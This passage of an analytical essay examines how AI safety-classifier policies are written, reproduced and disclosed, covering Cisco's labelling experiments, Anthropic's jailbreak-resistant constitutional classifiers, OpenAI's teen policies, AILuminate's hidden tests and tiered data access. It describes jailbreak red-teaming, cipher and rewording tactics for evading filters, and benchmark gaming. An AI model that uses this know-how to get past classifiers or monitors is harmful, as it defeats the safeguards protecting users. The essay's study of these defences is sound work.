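If the format alone determined the labels, two competent documents in that format would produce much the same labels. Berlin and Swanda never compared two such documents, but they had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions: Cisco's paragraph, its full document, and published definitions from OpenAI, Meta, MLCommons and Nvidia. The definitions disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, where most of them cover much the same content, but on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime.

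These figures are much higher than the disagreement between models reading the same document. When three yes-or-no labels are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so the models' rate of 84.2 for non-violent crime averages 56 per pair. Changing the definition altered roughly four to ten times as many labels as changing the model, although the comparison is approximate because the 56 covers only intent.

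Five of the six definitions were short, so some of the differences between their labels come from missing detail, and two long documents would probably produce more similar labels. But GPT-5.4 labelled many conversations about harassment and crime differently under Cisco's full document than under the one-paragraph definition derived from it. The paragraph leaves out the document's rulings on borderline cases, and a team that has only the format has to make most of those decisions again.

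The history of the harassment document offers a more direct comparison. The 26 requests that version 1.0 missed on HarmBench were 65 percent of those the human annotators considered harassment, which implies a total of about 40. The rest of the counts follow from the error rates in the paper:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment flagged | 14 | 21 |
| Harassment missed | 26 | 19 |
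| False alarms | 6 | 4 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The improvement is seven more correct flags and two fewer false alarms, so the sample is small. The size of the improvement may also depend on which version of the document the human annotators had read. If they used a version later than 1.0, their labels would fit the later rules better. Berlin and Swanda say the annotators had the full document but don't say which version.

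Version 1.0 already had the core of the format, including the same three required elements as the current document. It may not have had all ten parts, since Berlin and Swanda write of "introducing" the conservatism stance, which suggests they added it later. But they used conservatism only as a secondary adjustment, and the patches that led to version 1.5 were narrow, so most of the gain seems to have come from changes to the text within a similar structure. A team that followed the format competently could still have written something like version 1.0 and missed two thirds of the harassment.

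Research on other kinds of written rules also suggests that revision helps modestly. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied short principles that explain why people prefer one chatbot answer to another. They compared two ways of choosing an answer from the same list of principles: having a language model read the whole list and choose, or giving each principle that applied one vote. The two methods agreed 73 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 78 percent after weak principles were filtered out and others were rewritten using examples where they had failed.

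More text doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested written rules for judging whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable. With nine rules totalling 559 characters, the average score was 78.1 percent. It rose to 80.9 percent after a language model expanded the same rules to 8,021 characters.

### What the Cisco experiments leave open

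Berlin and Swanda didn't test the document's parts separately because they saw such tests as a way to find the shortest effective prompt, which was not their aim. The tests would also show an outside team whether a policy can work without dangerous examples.

Another gap is that each model labelled each conversation only once under each definition. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that a model can change its label on a borderline case when it reads the same document again. They argue that this is unlikely to affect their conclusions, since such variation can't exceed the disagreement between models. That is true on average, though not of every model. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that two models flag a particular conversation. If each run is independent, the chance that the models disagree is

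*p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²*

The part in square brackets is the average chance that a model contradicts itself in two runs. Only the last term is disagreement that comes from the models interpreting the rule differently, and a single run can't separate it from the rest.

Random variation can account for most of the disagreement between models. When Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same principles, the models agreed 73 percent of the time on which answer a principle favoured. Repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5 percent of the time. By the formula above, about 19.5 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would be random variation. The share may be smaller for Cisco's documents, because applying them is less subjective than judging which of two answers is better. But some of the disagreements that led Cisco to amend its documents might have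 disappeared on a second run.

Finally, an outside team would not have the customer conversations that Cisco used for refinement. It could refine its policy on part of WildChat and keep the rest for testing, but it would not find the same borderline cases. A bank's customers are likely to raise different problems from people chatting with a free public service.

### Which claims others can check

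Other researchers can already test most of Cisco's general claims, but few of its exact numbers.

| Claim | Possible with the format and public data | Needed to obtain Cisco's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree less when they read a long policy than a short definition | Write a policy and have several models label WildChat conversations under both | The policy documents and the list of sampled conversations |
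| Three models reading a policy agree more often than three people | Hire annotators and repeat the comparison on HarmBench | The policy documents and the annotators' labels |
| Studying disagreements leads to better rules | Apply the same procedure to a new policy | Both versions of the harassment document and the human labels |
| Short definitions of non-violent crime conflict with one another | Repeat the comparison with the five definitions printed in the paper | The exact prompt and list of conversations |
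| Most remaining disagreements are genuinely ambiguous | Examine the disagreements under a new policy | The 191 remaining cases and the rules that each model cited |

An independent team can reproduce the method in the first three rows, and success would be good evidence that the approach works outside Cisco. It wouldn't confirm the 57-fold figure or the F1 scores, which require the original text. The team can come closest to reproducing a result without the policy documents in the fourth row, since the paper prints the five short definitions and HarmBench is public. The final row depends most on the withheld text, because no one can judge whether a ruling is ambiguous without reading that text.

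To reproduce the WildChat figures, another team would need more than the policy documents. Cisco's production software chose the conversations, so the team would also need either that software or a list of the conversations it chose. The list would be much safer to release than the policy documents because the conversations are already public. Exact reproduction also depends on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continuing to offer the same versions of their models.

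### Attempts to reuse the approach

As of early October 2026, no team outside Cisco appears to have published a test of the ten-part format. The closest reuse is by Cisco. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) apply the idea to personal data, with a separate policy document for each of 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport and credit card numbers. Each document covers four aspects instead of ten parts: what belongs in the category, how much evidence is required, which characters to mark, and how to handle edge cases.

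Hsu and Berlin print sample guidance from the credit card document. The guidance covers the last four digits of a card number if the text identifies them as such, but not the security code. It also covers a number that fails the standard validity check, as long as the text presents it as a card number. GPT-5 Mini used documents like this one to relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, and Hsu and Berlin trained a small detector on the relabelled examples.

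The choice of rules had a large effect. In five categories of AI4Privacy, a public test set, 59 to 86 percent of the positive cases were positive only under the original labels. Many of these were numbers with no context to identify them, which the new rules exclude. Scored on the same answers, the trained detector found 92.3 percent of social security numbers under the new labels but only 23.7 percent under the old ones. Two other models reviewed a sample of the disputed cases and agreed with the new labels in 68 and 72 percent of them.

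Hsu and Berlin show that Cisco can adapt its approach to a new subject with a simpler structure, but not that outsiders can, since Berlin also co-wrote the original paper. They also didn't compare the long documents with short definitions. They plan to release example policy documents and some of the relabelled data, so outsiders should be able to examine the rules behind these results more closely than the rules behind the harassment results.

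An outside company, Astroware AI, has also rebuilt a related method, the one Anthropic used for its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues omitted some details of that method for security, but Astroware followed the general approach with its own policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the company's smaller model had an average F1 score of 90.9 percent on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers. Astroware ran the evaluation itself and modeled the style of its prompts on training data from some of the test publishers, which may have given it an advantage.

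This partial reproduction of the method shows that a small company can build a working classifier without Anthropic's policy document or the details it withheld. But Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist jailbreaks and tested them against people who spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. Average scores on public tests don't show whether Astroware's model would resist such attacks as well. The model also performed poorly in some languages, flagging 68.5 percent of safe prompts in a group of South Asian languages.

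Astroware's review of its classifier's errors shows again how much the results depend on the policy. The company examined 1,420 cases in which the classifier disagreed with the test labels and, applying its own rules, judged the label wrong in 731 of them (51.5 percent). One was a request for a joke about men, which the test had labelled harmful. Most people would probably agree with Astroware there. Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 score from 90.9 to 95.3 percent, but a company with a stricter policy could have rejected many of the corrections.

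### A trial with two teams

To test Cisco's claim directly, two teams could write harassment policies from the same format description. Both would start from the same one-sentence definition, have equal time, and use the same public conversations to find gaps. They would have no contact with each other or with Cisco. They should use different language models for drafting, since a shared model might produce the same rulings in both documents.

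Several models would then label a hidden set of conversations twice under each document. The organisers could calculate three rates of disagreement:

- between two runs of one model reading one document
- between two models reading one document
- between the two documents when the same model reads them

The difference between the first two rates would show how much of the disagreement between models exceeds random variation. Comparing the last two would test the format. If labels differed no more between documents than between models, the format and the short definition would be enough to produce nearly the same labels. If labels differed much more between documents, each team would have produced a consistent policy, but the labels would depend on which team wrote the policy.

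The second result might look like the earlier example, in which two policies each flag nine conversations. Models reading the same policy might label only 1 conversation in 1,000 differently, while switching policies would change 8 labels. Cisco's method would have worked for both teams, yet nearly half of the conversations flagged under one policy would pass under the other. Given the HarmBench figures for non-violent crime, this outcome is more likely than close agreement, at least for broad categories. Two hate speech policies might produce similar labels simply because most definitions of hate speech are similar.

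The trial would need many more positive cases than Cisco had. At a base rate of 0.88 percent, a random sample would need about 23,000 conversations to include 200 cases of harassment. It would take less work to screen a large collection with both documents and several short definitions, then test every conversation that any of them flags and a random sample of the rest. The results should include both positive agreement and disagreements per 1,000. Four teams would also be better than two, because they would provide six pairs of documents instead of one, and a single pair might be unusually similar or different by chance.

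Three extra conditions could show what the format contributes. The first is a short definition with a few explicit exclusions, which would test whether the other parts are necessary. The second is a long document with the same rulings in plain paragraphs. The third could adapt a control from *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which studied training on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The control was an invented handbook on careful work that copied the constitution's structure and tone but none of its subject matter. In the harassment trial, models could read the short definition together with a ten-part policy on counterfeit tickets. If they then disagreed less than with the short definition alone, some of the benefit would come from having a long, orderly document in the prompt, whatever its rules.

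Where their documents produce different labels, the teams should also record which rule determined each label. If most of the differences come from a few decisions, such as whether a single insulting note can count as harassment, Cisco could publish its rulings on those and leave out the adversarial examples.

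## Publishing part or all of the document

Anthropic, OpenAI and MLCommons have each published more than a format description, though all three withhold some material. Anthropic published the topics that one of its classifiers restricts and permits, and OpenAI released six complete policy documents. MLCommons publishes hazard definitions and practice prompts for its AILuminate benchmark but keeps the official test prompts secret.

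### Anthropic's lists for chemical weapons

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues published a constitution for a classifier that screens for information about chemical weapons. Their main text gives three restricted topics and three permitted ones, and refers readers to an appendix for the "full constitutions". They don't say which details they left out for security.

The restricted list in the appendix is about 150 words long. It covers conversations about Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at any stage from acquiring them to using them as weapons. It also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks, and information about access to chemical laboratories. The list names activities without explaining how to do them, and it doesn't name individual chemicals because it relies on the schedules that the treaty's organisation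 publishes online.

The permitted list is much longer, with well over a hundred entries of a few words each. About 40 are ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products or the chemistry of fireworks. Others have nothing to do with chemistry, such as gardening advice and film reviews. The list also includes crimes like phishing and counterfeiting. Anthropic doesn't want its chatbot to help with those, but they count as harmless here because the classifier only looks for chemical weapons information. Several entries use words from the restricted list in a harmless sense, such as "Increasing concentration when working".

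Even so, these are lists of topics, without the definitions, worked conversations or edge cases that Cisco's documents include. The entry closest to a boundary ruling permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", but it doesn't specify how vague the information has to be, which a labeller would soon want to know.

Sharma and colleagues printed more rulings in the instructions that the classifier receives with each conversation. The classifier should flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the hidden message, and any conversation too garbled to understand. It should pass an ordinary-looking recipe unless something about the request is strange. A person trying to evade the classifier could learn more from these few sentences than from the lists.

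Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a system that used a different constitution from the printed lists. That constitution covered a wider range of weapons, and the paper doesn't reproduce it. The attackers knew the system's architecture, but the paper doesn't mention anyone showing them the constitution. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every harmful question in a field, therefore doesn't show how well a classifier withstands attacks by people who have read its rules.

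### From a topic to a trained classifier

Anthropic turned the lists into training data using a language model it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The model wrote questions on the topics in both lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Software then produced variants of each example by translating it, rewording it or adding a known jailbreak technique, sometimes combining these methods. In the ticket category, the topic "copying a barcode" might become a request in Portuguese for a scene in a play about a forger.

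Anthropic also collected ordinary questions and answers from contractors. It trained one classifier on users' messages and another on the chatbot's replies. The second classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the list of permitted topics, keeping the contractors' material in both cases. Including the permitted-topic examples improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40 percent. These harmless examples help a classifier stop attacks because Anthropic chooses the threshold that stops the most attacks while keeping false alarms on public collections of conversations below fixed limits.

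Suppose an operator will accept 50 false alarms in 10,000 harmless requests. A classifier trained on the permitted topics might give only 50 of those requests a score above 0.6, so the operator can set the threshold there. A classifier without that training is more likely to give high scores to harmless questions about fireworks because they resemble questions about weapons, and might score 50 harmless requests above 0.8. The operator then has to raise the threshold to 0.8, and every attack that scores between 0.6 and 0.8 gets through.

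This experiment measured robustness, though Sharma and colleagues cite it as evidence that permitted topics limit over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Their direct evidence on over-refusal comes from preliminary tests, reported without figures. In those tests, they found topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier. In a further experiment, they removed one group of permitted topics at a time. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, particularly the one that reads replies, though no single group mattered most to both.

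These results support publishing the permitted list even when a developer withholds everything else. The list accounts for much of the classifier's performance, contains almost nothing dangerous, and would help users challenge a refusal. Someone could use it to disguise a harmful question, but the attackers Anthropic hired were already rewording their questions to sound harmless.

Publication also lets outsiders look for gaps in the lists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The published list of permitted topics mentions high-school chemistry several times but never university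 chemistry, so another possible cause is that the training data contained few harmless questions at that level.

An outside team could use the two lists and the description of the training process to build a similar classifier for chemical weapons, as Astroware did for other harms with its own policies. The team would need a model that will write the harmful examples. The team couldn't reproduce Anthropic's numbers, because those also depend on the generated data, the jailbreak collection and the underlying Claude models.

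### What the 2026 paper discloses

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), discloses more about Anthropic's system than the first paper did, but less about its policy. It refers to a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but prints none of it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a single example: Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.

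The paper does explain how the system reaches a decision. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

*z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)*

The paper gives these weights and the formulas for training the probe, but not the thresholds. It also describes two types of attack that had beaten the previous generation of classifiers and the changes Anthropic made in response. Software companies similarly disclose a flaw once they have a fix.

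In a month-long trial on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. Paid attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. Publishing the constitution would not let anyone else reproduce these figures, because the probe needs access to Claude's internal activity and the traffic is private. An outside team could still test the method by training a probe on an open-weight model under its own policy. Withholding the constitution therefore matters less for reproducing the results than for judging the rules, for example to a chemist who suspects that they prohibit too much or too little.

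### OpenAI's policies for teenagers

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced the release of six complete policy documents on 24 March. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Developers can give them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or to another model that reads a policy with each conversation. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much.

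OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* contains the policies and a validation set for each one, so that developers can measure the effect of any change they make. The pack is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people copy, modify and sell the material, and a separate usage policy applies.

The policy on dangerous activities, which covers viral challenges, risky stunts and procedures such as home piercing, is about 800 words long. The table compares it with the advice in the user guide that OpenAI wrote with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source safety tools.

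| Advice in the guide | Policy on dangerous activities |
|---|---|
| State the task and the exact form of the answer | States the task, but asks for "valid" or "invalid" in some places and one of four codes in another |
| Define the key terms | Defines four, including "facilitation" and "glorification" |
| Separate violating from non-violating content | Has one allowed class and three forbidden ones: promotion, instruction and dangerous procedures at home |
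| Give four to six short examples near the boundary | Illustrates 20 types of content and adds six labelled examples |
| Decide which rule wins in a conflict | Sends overlaps with self-harm, drugs or crime to another policy, without settling which one wins |
| Aim for 400 to 600 tokens | Is roughly twice that long |

The policy broadly follows the guide's structure but departs from some of its advice. The two forms of answer could cause trouble, since a program that expects "valid" might receive a code. A developer would have to choose one form and edit the text.

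Some of the examples show the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. A question about where to buy an ordinary medicine is allowed, but the same question is forbidden if the user wants the medicine for a dangerous challenge. A teenager who read this would know to leave out the reason, but would gain very little, because any pharmacy sells the medicine. Several of the forbidden examples are one-line instructions for a stunt, so OpenAI accepted that publishing the policy would repeat some harmful material. The policy contains nothing like the long adversarial conversations in Cisco's documents.

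The policy also leaves out several of Cisco's ten parts. It doesn't set a level of conservatism, give reasons for its labels, or specify whether the model should judge one message or the whole conversation. If a user mentions a challenge in one message and asks where to buy the medicine three messages later, the developer has to decide whether the earlier message counts. The guide's sample policy on spam is closer to Cisco's format in that it gives separate labels to spam and to requests for help writing it.

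The policies, the validation sets and the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are all public, so anyone can rebuild the whole filter. That is more than people usually need to reproduce a result. But OpenAI's announcement gives them no result to reproduce, because it reports no accuracy figures for the six policies. Outsiders can still produce the first figures themselves and challenge any rule they disagree with.

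There are some early signs of reuse. One of OpenAI's partners on the project, everyone.ai, has written an additional policy on risks such as excessive reliance on a chatbot. Promptfoo's *Teen Safety Plugins* describes four tests whose names match four of OpenAI's policies, but it doesn't credit the pack, so the connection is uncertain. Promptfoo also publishes some precise rulings of its own, including numerical limits on dieting and exercise advice for minors. A reply within these limits can still fail because of its tone or because it encourages concealment.

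### The policies OpenAI keeps private

The teen policies draw on OpenAI's experience, but the company says they "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes some of those safeguards. An internal model called Safety Reasoner compares the outputs of OpenAI's products with "a detailed taxonomy", which the company doesn't publish. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, smaller classifiers first select the conversations for Safety Reasoner to examine. OpenAI often applies stricter policies when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

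Withholding policies limits what outsiders can check about gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's main internal test, the model read several private policies at once and had to match the golden label under every one to count as correct. OpenAI also used internal policies for a second test, on a moderation dataset it released in 2022, and for a third it wrote a short prompt based on some of them. Other researchers can download the model and the 2022 dataset, but without the policies they can't tell whether a score that differs from OpenAI's comes from the model or from the rules they gave it.

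OpenAI doesn't explain why these policies are private. They could help people evade its filters, be commercially valuable, or contain embarrassing rules, as Meta's chatbot standards did. Its reasons for publishing the teen policies may go beyond helping developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*, OpenAI was then facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The company therefore had a strong interest in being seen to protect young people, but this doesn't make the policies less useful.

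### AILuminate and the hidden test

MLCommons has a different reason for secrecy because its AILuminate benchmark is for comparing chatbots. It publishes the hazard definitions so developers know what the test covers, and practice prompts so they can try it. It hides the official prompts to keep them out of chatbots' training data.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the prompts of a certain kind. Its developer runs 1,000 practice prompts, finds about 100 failures and corrects each one individually, which gives the chatbot a perfect practice score. It will still fail about 100 of 1,000 hidden prompts unless the corrections taught it something general. With only a public test, a developer who had memorised the answers and one who had improved the chatbot would both get a perfect score.

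Anthropic applied the same principle in its own research. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts based on techniques they had left out of the training data. Classifiers that read users' messages did worse on unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones, although the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. A test that used only familiar techniques would have made these classifiers look safer than they were.

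Hiding the prompts doesn't protect a test indefinitely. When MLCommons or anyone else sends prompts to a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it can record them unless a contract or technical barrier prevents this. Even if nobody sees the prompts, repeated attempts can make results look better than they should. At a true failure rate of 10 percent, the score on 1,000 prompts will usually fall within about 2 percentage points of that rate. A developer who submitted ten equally good versions and reported only the best result could expect to report a failure rate of about 8.5 percent. The organisers of a hidden test therefore need to limit attempts and replace the prompts from time to time.

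Outsiders also lose the chance to find mistakes in the official prompts. Astroware could dispute hundreds of labels in public tests because it could read the conversations, which outsiders can't do with a hidden set. The practice prompts partly make up for this. If the organisers draw both sets at random from one collection, the share of faulty prompts in the practice set is a good estimate of the share in the official one. Readers can also criticise the definitions, which determine what the test measures. Outsiders therefore lose less when a labelled test set is hidden than when the policy behind it is hidden.

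### Do the differences explain the choices?

The table sets the three releases side by side.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Restricted and permitted topics for chemical weapons | Six complete policies with validation sets | Hazard definitions and practice prompts |
| Kept back | The constitution for a wider range of weapons, and the training data | Internal policies | Official test prompts |
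| Severity of harm | Possible mass casualties | Mostly harm to individual teenagers | Varies by hazard |
| Use of the published text | Training a research classifier | A template for other developers | Defining what a benchmark covers |
| Already public | The list of controlled chemicals | Many of the stunts and restricted products | Similar definitions from several companies |
| What others can rebuild | A similar classifier | The complete filter | A similar test, but not the official scores |

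Developers disclosed less about more severe harms in only some cases. OpenAI published whole documents on risks to teenagers, while Anthropic printed only short lists for chemical weapons. But Cisco withheld its rules on harassment, disclosing less than Anthropic did about a more severe harm. Anthropic also printed one constitution on mass-casualty weapons in 2025 and withheld another in 2026.

Whether the text supports a live filter is a better predictor of publication. Anthropic published a constitution it had used for research but withheld the one behind the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released templates but withheld the policies that Safety Reasoner applies to its products. Cisco's withheld documents also support commercial classifiers. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro are an exception, since they published the policy for a classifier they offer for use. That policy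 has only about one line per category, however, so length may also matter.

Publication seemed safe partly because much of the material was already public. Anthropic's restricted topics add little to a treaty that anyone can read, and teenagers already know about viral challenges. But this doesn't explain why anyone chose to publish, since much of what a harassment policy covers is also public knowledge and Cisco still withheld its policy.

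The purpose of each release explains the choices more directly. Anthropic wanted to show researchers that its method worked, and a short example was enough. OpenAI wanted developers to use gpt-oss-safeguard, which can't classify anything without a policy. MLCommons wants developers to prepare for its test without learning the questions. These purposes explain what each organisation published better than what it withheld.

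The other differences are consistent with the choices but can't be shown to explain them, because there are few cases and the differences tend to occur together. For example, the policies behind live filters are also likely to be longer, more valuable to competitors and more useful to someone trying to evade the filters. OpenAI's decision on whether to publish a detailed live policy on a mild subject, such as spam, could help separate some of these explanations. If it published that policy but kept its biology policy private, the severity of the subject would be the more likely reason for secrecy. If it withheld both, the more likely reason would be to prevent evasion or protect commercial value.

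## Giving the full material only to approved researchers

A developer that won't publish a policy document can still offer controlled access to it. Biologists have worked out this option in more detail than AI companies have. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project closely parallels the Cisco case because it involved a screening system, examples that got past it, and a paper that other scientists needed some way to check.

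### Fixing the weakness before publishing it

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous viruses. Their software has mostly looked for similarity to known natural sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer. The tools changed the toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, and the screening software missed nearly all of the new versions. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* points out that nobody made the new versions in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

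Horvitz took the result to a workshop in October 2023, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute it. The team then followed the computer security custom of keeping a flaw confidential until there is a fix. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the main screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. The team extended the test to 72 proteins to make sure the fix worked for more than one toxin. In July 2024 it told the rest of the industry about the problem and where to get the updated software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

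A classifier developer could likewise fix mistakes in its policy before disclosing them. Cisco's hate speech document had no ruling on genocide denial, for example, and Cisco could add one before publishing the conversation that exposed the gap. But this wouldn't work for a deliberate exception, such as one for news reporting, because there is nothing to fix.

### Deciding what to put in the paper

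The first draft took about a month. According to Wittmann, the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what it could include and how to release the rest. Some government agencies and biosecurity specialists advised the team to share everything so that other people could repeat the work and build better defences, while others thought the possible consequences were too serious to share anything.

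Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. In Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, he says the team was willing to include people who could have repeated the experiment within a few hours because they were already in the room, and there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". His reasoning applies Shevlane and Dafoe's question of counterfactual possession to individual people.

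The team submitted a version to *Science* that withheld the most sensitive details and explained why. Horvitz says in the podcast that the peer reviewers asked for some of those details. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reports that the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. Microsoft's accounts don't mention a rejection. Whichever account is right, the reviewers' objection would also apply to a format description.

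Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, co-wrote the paper. She says the team asked what someone could do with each item in the material and whether publishing it would change the risk. This review led the team to publish more, and the final paper contains much information that was missing from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the version the team posted in December 2024.

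### Three tiers and an application form

The team sorted the items it was still worried about into three tiers, and IBBIS agreed to hold them. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent for a safety classifier.

| Restricted material | How it could help someone do harm | Equivalent for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The redesigned sequences | Saves the work of generating them | Adversarial example conversations |
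| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Shows which ones got through | The same conversations, with a record of which ones the classifier missed |
| The code | Produces new sequences | The tools and prompts that generate new conversations |

Cisco's worked examples fall between the first two rows. They include the correct label and the reasoning, but not necessarily the label that a particular classifier gave, so someone who stole them would still have to find out which ones work against that classifier.

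Under the procedure described in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS may declassify material once the risk subsides, and may hand the collection to another trusted organisation if it can no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration in perpetuity. Horvitz writes that, to Microsoft's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before.

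Alexanian says the team concentrated on reasons to turn people away and expected most applicants to qualify. Applicants must have a reason for wanting the data, and must either belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for why they don't. IBBIS sends rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

These accounts date from the launch in October 2025, so they contain no figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved, or how long a decision takes. Those figures would show whether the scheme works as Alexanian intended. The most useful figure would be how many approved researchers have repeated the results, because the peer reviewers wanted to make that possible.

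The accounts also don't specify what evidence would show that a risk had subsided, or whether anyone outside IBBIS hears appeals. IBBIS is not fully independent of the paper, because Alexanian co-wrote it and Microsoft, where Horvitz and Wittmann work, pays for the scheme. A researcher who suspected a mistake in the results would have to request the data from an organisation with an interest in those results. The committee may well be impartial, but it would be easier to trust if IBBIS published a summary of its refusals.

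### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A similar plan had failed more than a decade earlier, when no organisation was ready to hold the restricted material. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan submitted its paper to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that someone could use to repeat the experiments. US officials began looking for a way to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

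The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in February 2012. The participants, including flu researchers and journal representatives, concluded that partial publication was not workable in this case. Someone would have had to hold the missing details, decide who qualified to see them and enforce the conditions of access across many countries. The group doubted that anyone could set this up quickly under so many national and international laws. Speed mattered because countries monitoring bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for.

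At the end of March the US board examined revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Members had received new information about the risks and benefits. Fouchier had made it clearer, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

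The lack of a distribution system was only one reason for the outcome. Without one, the board had to choose between publishing in full and publishing a paper that hardly anyone could check or use. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper might have won more support if they could have proposed a working scheme for restricted access. But the majority also thought the revised papers were less dangerous than they had first appeared, and might have voted for full publication anyway.

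Microsoft and IBBIS avoided the problem by setting up their scheme before the paper came out. They also had less reason to hurry, because the screening companies already had the fix. A classifier developer could avoid the problem too by arranging access while writing its paper. Otherwise, reviewers or customers who asked for the document would have to wait while the developer found a host, wrote the conditions and chose a committee.

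### Controlled access in AI research

AI researchers have adopted simpler versions of the same idea. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied how people reword messages so that other people understand them but moderation software doesn't. The researchers withhold the full dataset of 700 altered messages, the prompts and the code, because the material could help people spread abuse and disinformation. "Validated researchers" can get it if they have a documented programme of work on safety, governance or reducing harm and agree to conditions on handling the data.

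The paper includes a checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Fillies and colleagues answer "yes" when asked whether they disclose everything needed to reproduce their main results, and "no" when asked whether the data and code are openly available. These answers are compatible if the first refers to reproducing the method. A reader can build another dataset from the description, but needs permission to repeat the original test on the same messages.

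The conditions set by Fillies and colleagues could exclude someone who only wants to check the published numbers. The checklist restricts the material to verified researchers with ongoing projects, and a sceptical reader may not have a project on the subject. IBBIS's conditions are broader because it treats checking a result as a legitimate reason for a request. Fillies and colleagues also don't name a committee or set a time limit for decisions. That is understandable for a small research team without an endowment, but it means access may depend on whether someone has time to answer an email.

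The restriction covers only part of the information that might help someone evade a filter. The paper includes a sample message and reports how well each type of alteration worked against each of seven models. Someone could identify the most effective type from the paper alone, and would need the restricted data only to save time.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) released part of their work more openly. In *DACE*, they train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and they direct readers to a public code repository. If that code includes everything needed to train the attacking model, a capable reader could use it to generate more attack prompts, so restricting the finished ones would offer little protection. IBBIS puts its code in a restricted tier for this reason.

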